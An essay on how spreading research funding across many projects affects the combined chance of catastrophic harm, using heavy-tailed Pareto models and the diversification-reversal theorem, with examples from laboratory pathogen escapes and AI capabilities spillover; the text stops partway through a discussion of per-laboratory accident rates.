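# Diversifying across research projects that carry small chances of severe harm

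## How research can cause severe harm, and what diversification means here

Diversification means spreading exposure over many separate risks instead of concentrating it in one. Investors and insurers rely on it, and research funders do something similar when they divide their money among many teams. Most research can do little damage, but some, such as work on dangerous pathogens or powerful AI systems, carries a small chance of very large-scale harm. A funder who backs many such projects accumulates these small chances of disaster along with the discoveries.

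Suppose a funder can back one research project or a hundred, and each has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing severe harm, which here means more than a million deaths. With one project, the chance of severe harm is 0.01%. With a hundred independent projects, the chance that at least one causes severe harm is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. The hundred projects are also expected to do more good than the one, so the question is whether the chance of severe harm rises by more than the expected good does.

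Advice to funders tends to cover one project at a time. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of what AI firms publish, advises researchers and funders to be more reluctant to support work that does harm as well as good. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* calls for quantifying the risks and benefits of work on dangerous pathogens before it starts. A funder could follow both recommendations and still not know the combined risk of a hundred projects, each with an acceptable risk on its own.

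### Four routes from research to harm

The most familiar way research can cause severe harm is through a laboratory accident. In 1977 H1N1 influenza, by then extinct in humans, reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) attributes its return to an accidental release. The virus closely resembled strains from 1949–1950, and many samples were sensitive to temperature, a trait of the weakened viruses that vaccine researchers grow. The illness was mild in people under 21, and estimates of the worldwide death toll vary widely.

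Research can also cause harm when nobody in the laboratory makes a mistake. One way is hazardous publication, the release of true information that helps someone cause severe harm. By 2011, two research teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air, and scientists, journals and governments argued over whether to publish the full methods.

Deliberate misuse of a result overlaps with hazardous publication, since a misuser often learns of the result by reading about it. But people may also misuse a useful tool that nobody would think of withholding. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, can produce such tools. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for fine-grained control of an AI system's behaviour may also raise the risk of catastrophe, because malicious people can use them too. *Position* (2026),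 a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, also calls deliberate misuse a real risk. Neither paper concludes that alignment research should stop.

The remaining route is capabilities spillover, which can happen without an accident or malicious intent. Research meant to make AI safer also makes it more capable or more profitable, and so speeds up the arrival of systems that nobody yet knows how to make safe. The standard case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The safety rationale is that raters will reward harmless behaviour. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that the same training also makes an erratic raw model much more usable.

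It is hard to estimate how much this speeds things up. Two commenters on the essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* gave different estimates of the effect of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022 after training of this kind. One guessed that the release brought artificial general intelligence forward by one to four weeks, while the other thought it was closer to eight to sixteen. They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from the feedback training.

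Accidents, publications and misuse usually cause no harm, but occasionally they cause harm of almost any size. In August 2003 a student in Singapore caught SARS from a contaminated laboratory sample and, according to Dhawan and colleagues, infected none of 84 known contacts, whereas the 1977 influenza spread around the world. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, describe the usual way to model such losses, which is to multiply a random size by 1 if a triggering event occurs and by 0 if it does not. The probability of that event is called the trigger probability, *p*. Capabilities spillover fits this model less well, because each project may have a small and nearly certain accelerating effect, while any disaster would come later and from many causes at once.

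### Heavy tails and infinite means

These risks are hard to add up because the harm could be almost any size. Human height varies much less. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the heights of the tallest and shortest adult men on record as 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8, so one more person entering a room of a hundred can't change the average height by much.

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than a thousand people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million, about 64 times as large, because a handful of plagues caused most of the deaths. A distribution like this, in which rare but very large values make up most of the total, is called heavy-tailed.

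The simplest heavy-tailed model is the Pareto distribution. Measure harm in units of the smallest harm the model covers, so that every harm X is at least 1. Then

P(X > x) = x^(−α), for x of 1 or more.

α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Newman's exponent describes a slightly different curve and is larger by 1. The chance of a harm at least a thousand times the minimum is one in a million if α is 2, one in a thousand if α is 1, and about one in 32 if α is 0.5.

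If a project has probability p of triggering a harmful event, the chance that it causes harm above x is p·x^(−α), where x is a multiple of the smallest harm such an event can cause. For example, if a project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting an outbreak, and every outbreak kills at least a thousand people, then a million deaths corresponds to x = 1,000. The chance of harm above that level is one in a million if α is 1 and about one in 32,000 if α is 0.5, even though an outbreak is equally likely in both cases.

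The exponent also decides whether the harm has an average. The mean of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under the curve P(X > x). Between 0 and 1 that area is 1, since every harm is at least 1. From 1 up to some large value M the area is

(M^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α), or ln M when α is exactly 1.

If α is greater than 1, this approaches 1/(α − 1) as M grows, so the mean is finite. If α is 1 or less, it grows without limit and the mean is infinite, because larger harms become less likely too slowly to offset their size. A small trigger probability does not make the mean finite, because a thousandth of an infinite mean is still infinite.

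Stopping the sum at M gives the mean of a capped harm, one that cannot exceed M, and shows how much depends on the cap:

| Tail exponent α | Chance of exceeding 1,000 | Mean if harm is capped at 1,000 | Mean if harm is capped at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 32 | 62 | 1,999 |

Random quantities with infinite means are easy to produce. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give an example that anyone can try in a spreadsheet, which is to divide 1 by a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The result exceeds x when the draw falls below 1/x, which has probability 1/x, so the results follow the Pareto distribution with α equal to 1. The average of a thousand such values is typically near 9, and the average of a million is typically near 16. About one in a thousand sets of a thousand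 values includes a value above a million, which alone lifts the average past 1,000. Any average taken from data is finite, but Newman explains that when the underlying mean is infinite, the average varies enormously from one sample to the next, so one sample's average is not a reliable guide to the next.

No disease can kill more people than are alive, so every real harm has a cap and therefore a finite mean. Chen and Wang, whose subject is finance, where the total amount of money is also finite, reply to this objection that infinite-mean models often fit the observations better. They add that a finite average in the data is not evidence against such a model, because every data set has one, and that the test is whether the average settles as data accumulate. A modeller can always impose a cap or a thinner tail, but the results then vary with the correction chosen, as the bottom row of the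 table shows.

Cirillo and Taleb give the cap more weight and reach a similar conclusion. They say the mean number of epidemic deaths only appears infinite, because deaths cannot exceed the world population (7.7 billion when they wrote). But recorded epidemics fall so far below that limit that the data look the same with or without it. Once they account for the limit, their estimate of the mean rises from 4.9 million deaths to 7 million. The mean is therefore finite, but the historical average still understates it.

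Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed their data and found that a power-law tail may fit, but that distributions with lighter tails could explain the data equally well. Historical epidemics are also not a sample of laboratory escapes, so researchers have to estimate tail exponents for escapes separately. An infinite-mean model is reasonable for thresholds far below the cap, such as a million deaths, if the data support a heavy enough tail, but it is a bad model for harms of several billion deaths, where the cap largely determines the probabilities.

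### Splitting a budget and adding projects

People use "diversifying" for two different acts, and much confusion about risky research comes from failing to distinguish them. The first is splitting a fixed budget, as when a funder with $100 million gives $1 million to each of a hundred projects instead of giving it all to one. The second is adding projects, as when a funder who supports one $1 million project decides to support a hundred, and spends $100 million instead of $1 million. Both can result in the same hundred projects, but the alternative to splitting is one $100 million project, while the alternative to adding is one $1 million project.

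The economist Paul Samuelson made the same distinction for bets and insurance in a short 1963 article, *Risk and Uncertainty*. He had offered some lunch companions a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused, but said he would accept a hundred such tosses. A hundred tosses give a better than 99% chance of coming out ahead, but they also raise the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson replied that the colleague should have asked for a hundred tosses at a hundredth of the stake, winning $2 or losing $1 on each. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures likewise doubles the range of its possible losses. Dividing the same ships among more owners does reduce the risk to each owner.

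Samuelson also proved that someone who would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth within a range must refuse any sequence of such bets that keeps their wealth within that range. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, recounts that Stephen Ross and others later showed the limits of this result by finding cases in which a consistent decision-maker refuses one bet but accepts many. Those cases involve people whose attitude to a bet changes with their wealth, and they don't change the difference between adding risks and subdividing them.

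Adding research projects and splitting a research budget affect risk differently. When a funder adds projects, each with its own independent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster rises whatever the shape of the tail, though the good may or may not rise as fast. When a funder splits a budget, the total stake may stay the same, and the chance of a large loss can then go up or down, depending on the tail exponent. This assumes that a project with a hundredth of the money can do only a hundredth of the harm. If a $1 million laboratory can release the same virus as a $100 million one, splitting the budget among small laboratories adds risks.

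The usual case for diversification is a strong argument for splitting a stake across many projects. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) recounts how finance has built on this argument since Harry Markowitz's work in 1952. Suppose a funder holds a hundredth of the stake in each of a hundred independent projects. Some turn out worse than expected and others better, so the deviations largely cancel. If one project typically deviates from its expected loss by σ, the average of n projects typically deviates by σ/√n. With a hundred projects, the deviation is a tenth as large, and a total loss far above the expected one is much less likely.

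That argument assumes a finite expected loss. The √n rule also needs a finite variance, which a Pareto loss has only when α is above 2. When α is between 1 and 2, the errors still cancel, but more slowly. At 1.5, for example, a hundred projects cut the typical deviation to about a fifth. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average of independent losses grows without limit as their number rises. Spreading can then increase risk. For Pareto losses this heavy, Chen and colleagues proved that splitting the same total exposure raises the chance of exceeding any given threshold above the smallest possible loss.

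## Why spreading heavy-tailed losses can raise the chance of a large one

Economists had known for decades that the case for diversification depends on the tail of the distribution when Chen and colleagues first posted their theorem in 2022. Samuelson made the classical case in *General Proof that Diversification Pays* (1967), proving that anyone averse to risk does best to divide a fixed sum equally among independent investments with the same distribution, provided the variance is finite. His proof does not cover losses with an infinite mean, and Chen and colleagues found that spreading Pareto losses of that kind increases the risk.

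Early work on that exception used stable distributions. The sum of independent draws from a stable distribution has the same shape as one draw, only stretched and perhaps shifted. Leaving the shift aside, the average of n draws behaves like one draw multiplied by n^(1/α − 1). For a hundred draws with α = 1.5, the multiplier is about 0.22, so averaging reduces the risk. With α = 1 it is exactly 1, and the average of a hundred losses is as risky as a single loss. With α = 0.5 it is 100, so the average behaves like a single loss made a hundred times larger. In *Portfolio Analysis in a Stable Paretian Market* (1965), Eugene Fama worked out when diversifying helps if investment returns follow stable distributions.

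Between 2004 and 2009 the economist Rustam Ibragimov proved broader results for a large class of risks built from stable distributions with α below 1. For any positive level of loss, a portfolio spread across such risks is more likely to exceed that level than a single risk is, and dividing the stake more evenly raises the probability further. But insurers and risk managers more often model catastrophes with Pareto tails, because under general conditions the part of a loss above a high threshold approximately follows a distribution in the Pareto family. The theorem by Chen and colleagues covers the Pareto case.

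Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent losses with the same Pareto distribution, let α be 1 or less, and let X be a single loss of the same kind. Choose any shares θ₁, …, θₙ that add up to 1. Then, for every threshold x,

P(θ₁X₁ + … + θₙXₙ > x) ≥ P(X > x).

If at least two of the shares are positive, the inequality is strict for every x above 1, the smallest possible loss. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance, meaning that one loss is at least as likely as another to exceed any given threshold. The term "diversification reversal" refers to this larger chance at every threshold.

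Dominance is a strong conclusion because it doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk. The single loss is smaller than the spread portfolio's loss at every percentile, including the median and the 99th, so anyone who prefers smaller losses should prefer the single loss.

### Two losses with a tail exponent of one half

Paul Embrechts and colleagues worked out a simple, exact answer for one case in 2002, and Embrechts, Lambrigger and Wüthrich opened a later paper with it. A funder faces two independent losses, each of which exceeds x with probability 1/√x, and can bear one in full or half of each.

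The average of the two exceeds x when their sum exceeds s = 2x. If X₁ is above s − 1, the sum is certain to exceed s, because X₂ is at least 1. If X₁ takes a smaller value u, then X₂ must exceed s − u. Adding up these possibilities gives

P(X₁ + X₂ > s) = 1/√(s − 1) + ∫ ½ u^(−3/2) (s − u)^(−1/2) du, with u running from 1 to s − 1,

which simplifies to 2√(s − 1)/s. Putting 2x back in place of s, the average exceeds x with probability √(2x − 1)/x.

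We can compare this with 1/√x by squaring both. The average has the larger chance when (2x − 1)/x² is greater than 1/x, which is true for every x above 1.

Severe harm again means more than a million deaths, which corresponds to x = 100 if the smallest harmful event kills 10,000 people. A single loss exceeds that level with probability 10%, and the average of two exceeds it with probability 14.1%. The average exceeds 100 when the sum exceeds 200, and the chance that at least one of the two losses exceeds 200 by itself is 13.6%. The other 0.5 percentage points come from pairs that add up to more than 200 although neither loss exceeds 200 alone.

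### Frequency against size

Chen and colleagues explain the theorem by two competing effects. Spreading a stake makes losses more frequent, because more projects can go wrong, but it makes each loss smaller. Which effect is larger depends on the tail exponent.

Suppose a funder divides the stake equally among n projects. One project can push the total above a high threshold x only if its own loss, before scaling, exceeds nx. The chance of that is (nx)^(−α), which is n^(−α) times the chance for an undivided stake. But there are now n projects that could do it. At high thresholds, where one huge loss is the usual cause, the combined chance is therefore about

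n × n^(−α) = n^(1−α)

times the chance for a single project. When α is below 1, frequency wins and the ratio is above 1.

| Tail exponent α | 2 projects | 10 projects | 100 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 3.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Spreading across ten projects doubles the chance of a very large loss if α is 0.7 and cuts it by about two thirds if α is 1.5. At α = 1 the two effects balance as the threshold grows, but spreading still slightly raises the chance of a large loss at any finite threshold. The average of two such losses exceeds x with probability 1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²), which is 1.03% at x = 100, compared with 1% for one loss.

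The ratio describes only high thresholds, whereas the theorem covers all of them. For two equal shares, a short argument closes the gap. Write F for the chance that one loss exceeds x, and G for the chance that it exceeds 2x. The average of the two losses is sure to exceed x in each of these cases, which do not overlap:

- X₁ is above 2x, which has probability G.
- X₁ is between x and 2x, and X₂ is above x, which has probability (F − G)F.
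- X₁ is at most x, and X₂ is above 2x, which has probability (1 − F)G.

The three probabilities add up to F² + 2G(1 − F). If 2G is at least F, the total is at least F² + F(1 − F), which equals F, the chance that one full-sized project causes a loss above x. The condition means that two half-sized projects' individual chances of causing a loss above x add up to at least F. For a Pareto loss, 2G is 2^(1−α) times F, so the condition holds exactly when α is 1 or less.

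Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, extended the comparison to portfolios that are both already spread. They prove that moving part of a larger share to a smaller one raises the chance of exceeding every threshold above the minimum. Any portfolio can reach equal shares through a series of such steps. Eleven equal projects are therefore riskier than ten, and ten riskier than nine, so diversification brings no benefit however many projects there are.

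They also prove that if losses follow a power law with α of 1 or less above some level, spreading raises the chance of exceeding any threshold above that level, however the smaller losses are distributed. The argument for two projects still holds in this case because it uses only the chances of exceeding x and 2x.

Exponents below 1 appear in several fields. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) collects published estimates, including 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and from cyberattacks, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. For banks' losses from fraud, error and failed systems, the estimates were below 1 in six of eight lines of business, though only two were significantly below 1. The earthquake range is too wide to show whether spreading helps. At high thresholds, ten projects would carry two and a half times the risk of one if the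 exponent were 0.6, and a third of the risk if it were 1.5.

Spreading can still raise the chance of a very large loss when a funder cannot tell whether α is above or below 1, because the two possibilities do not cancel out. Suppose α is equally likely to be 0.7 or 1.5, and the threshold is a thousand times the smallest loss. The heavier tail, α = 0.7, then accounts for more than 99% of the chance that a single project passes the threshold, so spreading over ten projects still roughly doubles the risk. At higher thresholds, the heavier tail accounts for even more of the risk.

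### Losses that need a trigger

The trigger model, in which a project causes a loss only if a triggering event occurs, fits research better than one in which every project produces a loss of at least 1. The reversal still holds in the trigger model, by part (ii) of the theorem by Chen and colleagues, as long as the size of each Pareto loss does not depend on whether its triggering event occurs.

If the triggers are independent and each has probability p, then in the argument for two projects the chance of exceeding x becomes pF and the chance of exceeding 2x becomes pG. The condition that twice the second is at least the first does not change. The ratio n^(1−α) at high thresholds does not change either, because p multiplies the risk of both the spread portfolio and the single project. Making every project safer by the same factor therefore lowers the total risk but leaves spreading just as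 harmful relative to choosing a single project.

Take p = 1%, α = 0.5 and x = 100. A single project causes harm above the threshold with probability 1% × 10%, or 0.10%. If the funder splits the budget in two, there are two ways to exceed it:

- Exactly one trigger occurs, with probability 1.98%, and that project's loss exceeds 200 before halving, with probability 7.07%.
- Both triggers occur, with probability 0.01%, and the average of the two losses exceeds 100, with probability 14.1%.

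Together these come to 0.14%. Double disasters contribute only about a hundredth of it.

Chen, Hu and colleagues allow the triggers to depend on one another in any way, including one event that sets off every project, as long as all the triggers have the same probability and the sizes of the losses are independent. *Further Developments on Stochastic Dominance for Convex Combinations of Infinite-Mean Random Variables* (2025) extends the triggered version to wider families of losses with infinite means.

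Dependence between the sizes of the losses matters more. If the losses always rise and fall together, splitting the budget changes nothing, since two halves of identical losses add up to one whole loss. The original theorem covers independent losses and some that tend to offset one another. The reversal also holds for certain positively dependent losses, such as those Chen, Hu and colleagues built from a shared random shock, but nobody has proved it for positive dependence in general. Projects that share a method or a supplier may not fit any of the proven cases.

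### How much depends on an infinite mean

If losses have a finite mean, spreading a stake can raise the chance of exceeding some thresholds only if it lowers the chance of exceeding others. Splitting the stake among projects with the same loss distribution leaves the mean unchanged. The mean of a loss X is the area under the curve P(X > x), so the curves for the spread and the concentrated stake enclose the same area, and neither can lie above the other everywhere.

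An infinite mean removes this obstacle but does not guarantee the reversal. The St Petersburg lottery is a counterexample. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on, so the expected payout is infinite. If the payouts are treated as losses, Chen, Hu and colleagues show that the average of two always dominates a single one, but the average of three does not. A single loss reaches 8 or more with probability 25%, while the average of three does so with probability 23.8%. Spreading lowers the chance of reaching some thresholds because there are gaps between the possible losses.

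*Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, by Peng Liu and Tiantian Mao, covers harm that accumulates over time. In its model, losses of random size arrive at random moments, and a funder can bear one such stream in full or shares of several. The paper shows that spreading raises the chance of exceeding every threshold over every length of time if and only if two conditions hold. First, no event reduces the accumulated harm. Second, however the stake is divided in two, the two parts together produce individual losses above any given size at least as often as the undivided stake does. The argument for two projects uses the same comparison of frequency and size.

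If the condition fails, whether the reversal holds can depend on the length of the period. Liu and Mao constructed a stream of losses for which the reversal fails over a short period but, for any given division of the stake, holds over all sufficiently long ones. Two funders could then reach different conclusions about the same projects if one judged the portfolio over a short grant cycle and the other over decades.

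### What a cap on harm changes

Any real harm has a cap, so its mean is finite and spreading cannot raise the chance of exceeding every threshold. Suppose that harm shrinks in proportion to the grant, so that a project can do harm of at most M with the whole budget and at most M/2 with half of it. If the funder splits the budget between two projects, the total can exceed M/2 only if both cause harm.

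The table uses the earlier example, with p = 1% and α = 0.5, but caps the harm from a project with the full budget at 150. Each half-sized project can then do harm of at most 75.

| Threshold x | One project | Two half-sized projects, no cap | Two half-sized projects, capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32% | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 0.14% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 100 | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.00017% |
| 140 | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0.00008% |

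At a threshold of 100, the cap turns a 40% increase in risk into a nearly 600-fold reduction compared with a single project. The average loss can now exceed 100 only if both triggers occur, which has a probability of one in 10,000. Even then, it does so only 1.7% of the time, compared with 14.1% without the cap.

For thresholds below M/2, the cap makes no difference, because it matters only when a loss reaches it, and by then that project's share alone has taken the total to the threshold or beyond. In *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, Chen and colleagues prove a general version in which each loss has its own cap and each project its own share. For thresholds up to the smallest product of a project's cap and share, a spread portfolio of capped losses has the same exceedance probabilities as one without caps, and is still riskier than a single project.

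Deaths are capped at the world population, about 8 billion. If a funder split a budget among a hundred projects, and harm shrank in proportion, each project could kill at most 80 million people. A threshold of a million deaths is far below that, so for losses with α below 1 the split would raise the chance of passing it. Passing a billion deaths would take disasters in at least thirteen projects, so the split would make that less likely.

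Ibragimov and Walden (2007), in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, had reached a similar conclusion for capped versions of Ibragimov's stable-type risks. At a given threshold, their proof compares the extra risk that spreading adds without a cap to the chance that at least one loss would have exceeded the cap, since the cap affects the total only in that case. As the cap rises, that chance shrinks towards zero while the extra risk stays the same, so spreading is still harmful when the cap is high enough.

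They estimated how high the cap must be for risks with α = 0.85, taking as the threshold the loss that a single uncapped risk exceeds 1% of the time. To guarantee that spreading raises the chance of exceeding this threshold, the cap had to be about 2,700 times the threshold for two risks and about 24,700 times for thirty-five. They warned that these figures rest on rough bounds and that the true requirement may be much lower. It is much lower for Pareto losses, where a later result by Chen and colleagues requires a cap of only twice the threshold for two equal shares and thirty-five times for thirty-five.

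If every possible harm has a cap, whether the reversal should trouble a funder depends on what the funder wants to avoid. A funder who wants to keep harm below a fixed level, and doesn't care how far harm exceeds it, should concentrate the budget when that level is low enough relative to the cap. A funder who considers each further death worse than the last should spread the budget, because Samuelson's argument applies to any harm with a cap. Ibragimov and Walden doubt that real decision-makers always see each further loss as worse. They point to limited liability, under which a company's owners lose nothing more once it is bankrupt, and to experiments in which people seemed to give each additional loss less weight than the one before.

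### Small harms and unequal projects

Spreading can raise the chance of a small harm even when the tail isn't heavy. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing harm of 1 and otherwise causes none. If the funder splits the budget between two independent projects of this kind, each can cause harm of one half. The chance that total harm exceeds any given level below one half rises from 1% to 1.99%, because either project can now cause it. The chance that total harm exceeds a level between one half and 1 falls from 1% to 0.01%.

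Vincent (2026) proved in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* that this pattern holds for independent losses of any kind. There is always a range of thresholds, starting at zero, in which the spread portfolio is at least as likely as the concentrated one to exceed each threshold. A heavy tail changes how far the range extends. For Pareto losses with α of 1 or less, the range has no upper limit, and the result becomes the reversal theorem.

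The guarantee can be weak for a particular distribution. For a portfolio split equally between two Pareto losses with α = 2, it covers only levels up to 0.71 times the smallest possible loss, which both the split portfolio and a single project are certain to exceed. Splitting does raise the risk at some higher levels. The chance of exceeding 1.2 times the smallest loss is 69% for one project and 84% for the average of two. So if the number of minor accidents rises after a funder splits a budget, that is not evidence that large ones have become more likely.

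Vincent's main result, which he calls the one-basket theorem, also covers projects that differ in risk. Because no single project is typical, he compares the spread portfolio with a lottery that gives one project the whole budget. A project with a 30% share of the spread portfolio has a 30% chance of winning the lottery. Spreading is at least as likely as the lottery to produce a loss above any given size if, for each project, x·P(X > x) never falls as x grows. Pareto losses with α of 1 or less meet this condition, even if their exponents and smallest losses differ. Projects with different trigger probabilities also meet it, because a trigger probability multiplies x·P(X > x) by a constant.

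Consider two projects with α = 0.5 and trigger probabilities of 1% and 3%. At x = 100, dividing the budget equally carries a 0.28% chance of exceeding the threshold. Funding one project in full, chosen by a fair coin toss, carries a 0.20% chance, and funding only the safer project carries 0.10%. The theorem is a reason to concentrate, but it does not identify the safer project. In this example, choosing the safer project instead of a random one lowers the chance by 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.08 from funding a random project instead of splitting.

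The same theorem favours spreading when it is applied to gains. If the benefits of research are Pareto with α of 1 or less, a funder who divides the budget is more likely to exceed any given level of benefit above the minimum. Chen and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper on profits that this could explain why venture capital firms back many start-ups even if they are not averse to risk.

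## Whether a smaller grant carries a smaller risk

An investor who holds a tenth of an investment bears a tenth of its losses, and the reversal theorem treats projects the same way. In the triggered version by Chen and colleagues, a project with a tenth of the budget is as likely to go wrong as one with the whole budget, but does a tenth of the harm when it does. In research, the harm need not shrink with the budget. If a laboratory with a tenth of the money lets a contagious virus escape, the virus is just as deadly. The effect of splitting a budget therefore depends on whether a smaller grant reduces the size of the harm, the chance of causing it, or neither.

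### Three ways a split can change the risk

Suppose a funder divides one budget equally among ten projects instead of giving it all to one. If the severity of the possible harm shrinks with the grant but its probability does not, the theorem's assumption holds. Trials of ten different drugs come close to this, since a trial with a tenth of the participants can injure only a tenth as many.

If splitting a grant ten ways reduces the chance of an accident instead of its severity, each project is a tenth as likely to have one, but an accident would be just as bad. This might be the case when ten teams divide up the experiments that one team would have done.

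A smaller grant may reduce neither the chance of harm nor its severity. For example, ten small laboratories might each be as likely to release the same virus as one large laboratory would have been. Splitting the budget among them would then create ten risks of that size instead of one.

One formula covers these cases and those between them. It is not from the papers on diversification, but it follows from the Pareto model in a few lines. Suppose each of n projects receives 1/n of the budget. Each project's trigger probability is then the full project's p multiplied by n^(−q), and its harm is the full project's harm multiplied by n^(−s). If q or s is 1, the corresponding quantity shrinks in proportion to the grant, and if it is 0, the quantity does not shrink.

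For one project to push the total above x by itself, its harm before scaling must exceed x·n^s, which has probability (x·n^s)^(−α). Each project therefore passes the threshold with probability p·n^(−q)·x^(−α)·n^(−αs), and n projects are together about n times as likely to do so. Dividing by p·x^(−α), the chance for a single fully funded project, leaves

n^(1 − q − αs).

Splitting raises the risk when q + αs is below 1 and lowers it when the sum is above 1. The earlier ratio n^(1−α) is the special case in which only harm shrinks. Like that ratio, the formula is an approximation for high thresholds. It also assumes that triggers are rare and the threshold is below any cap.

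| What shrinks with the grant | q | s | Ten projects, α = 0.7 | Ten projects, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| Chance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The tail exponent matters only if harm shrinks with the size of the grant. If neither the harm nor its probability shrinks, splitting the money across projects is dangerous even without a heavy tail. For example, if every outbreak killed exactly two million people, ten projects would be about ten times as likely as one to cause severe harm, again defined as more than a million deaths.

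If a project's potential harm doesn't shrink with its grant, a cap on harm no longer protects the funder either. Splitting a budget among a hundred projects makes a billion deaths less likely when harm shrinks with the grant. When it doesn't, each project can still kill a billion people, and the split makes that outcome up to a hundred times as likely.

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the single project's trigger probability equal to the average of the spread projects' probabilities, weighted by their shares, so that the two options would have the same expected harm if the mean were finite. Research projects need not meet this condition. Where the mean is finite, a split multiplies expected harm by n^(1−q−s), which is 10 for ten projects if neither trigger probability nor severity shrinks with grant size. With α above 1, a split can raise the chance of passing a high threshold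 only if it also raises expected harm. With α below 1, it can raise that chance even when expected harm from capped losses stays the same.

### How much harm a small project can do

For a contagious pathogen, s is close to 0. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the death toll of an escaped influenza strain by multiplying three numbers: the world's population, the share of people infected in past pandemics (24% to 38%), and the share of those infected who die. None of the three depends on the laboratory's size or budget. Their lowest figures, which include a fatality rate of 1%, give about 17 million deaths.

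One infected worker can be enough to start an outbreak, whether the laboratory is small or large, though the number of other workers may affect how quickly someone notices the infection. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, simulated a community of 1,000 people, 20 of them laboratory workers, in which one worker catches a virus resembling the original SARS-CoV-2. With no routine testing, the infection reached at least 50 people within 100 days in 42% of the simulations.

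*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) notes that an accidental release of some agents can do only limited damage, either because of how they spread, as with anthrax and haemorrhagic fever viruses, or because few people are susceptible. For these agents, the amount a laboratory holds could matter, and a small project might do less harm than a large one. But an accident whose harm is proportional to the size of the project will rarely kill a million people. Severe harm usually requires something that spreads or that other people can copy, and neither process depends on the size of the original grant.

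Once a dangerous method is public, the harm someone can do with it does not depend on what it cost to discover. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, both of the teams that made H5N1 bird flu pass between ferrets worked under subcontracts of a larger award from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, so each result came from only part of one grant. A Canadian team later rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus from purchased DNA, reportedly for about $100,000. Earlier examples in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* include work on a poxvirus that evaded immunity and on the vulnerability of the milk supply to botulinum toxin.

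These cases show that a modest project can produce a dangerous result, but estimating how often would require a count of the modest projects that didn't. Some experiments have a minimum cost. If a tenth of a grant is too little to pay for a containment laboratory, the small project cannot do the dangerous work, and q is in effect well above 1. Splitting the grant would then make the portfolio safer, though it might also remove the research the funder wanted.

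Capabilities spillover is the risk most likely to shrink with the grant, since a smaller alignment project probably speeds up AI by less. But the harm from faster progress would come from the same AI systems whichever project contributed to them, so the losses would be correlated and splitting the budget would change little.

Companies' losses from fraud, error and failed systems provide a measured value of s from outside science. Shih, Samad-Khan and Medapa, in *Is The Size Of An Operational Loss Related To Firm Size?*, found that the size of a loss grew only as revenue to the power 0.23, so a firm with a tenth of another's revenue would suffer losses about 59% as large. Revenue explained only about 5% of the variation in loss size, and they suspected that most of the rest came from the type of business, the quality of management and internal controls.

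If research harms had the same exponent and the trigger probability did not shrink, splitting a budget among ten projects would multiply the risk by 6.9 at α = 0.7 and by 4.5 at α = 1.5. But smaller firms may also have fewer losses. In *Data Scaling for Operational Risk Modelling*, Na, Couto Miranda and colleagues (2005) found a strong relationship between the gross revenue of a bank's units and their weekly total losses, which reflect both how often losses happen and how large each one is. The two findings are compatible if a large business has many more losses but only slightly bigger ones. That would be close to the case in which a smaller grant reduces only the chance of harm.

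### Whether accidents follow laboratories or hours worked

When s is near 0, splitting a budget for work on contagious pathogens among n projects multiplies the risk by about n^(1−q). For ten projects, the factor is 10 if every laboratory adds the same risk whatever its size, about 3 if q is one half, and 1 if risk is proportional to hours worked and the budget buys the same number of hours either way. Splitting the budget ten ways lowers the risk only if a project with a tenth of the money carries less than a tenth of the risk.

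Some of the available accident rates are per laboratory and others are per worker. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at US sites registered to handle dangerous pathogens, or about 0.2% per laboratory each year. They also cite three infections in 634,500 hours of work at NIAID's own laboratories, or about 1% per full-time worker each year.

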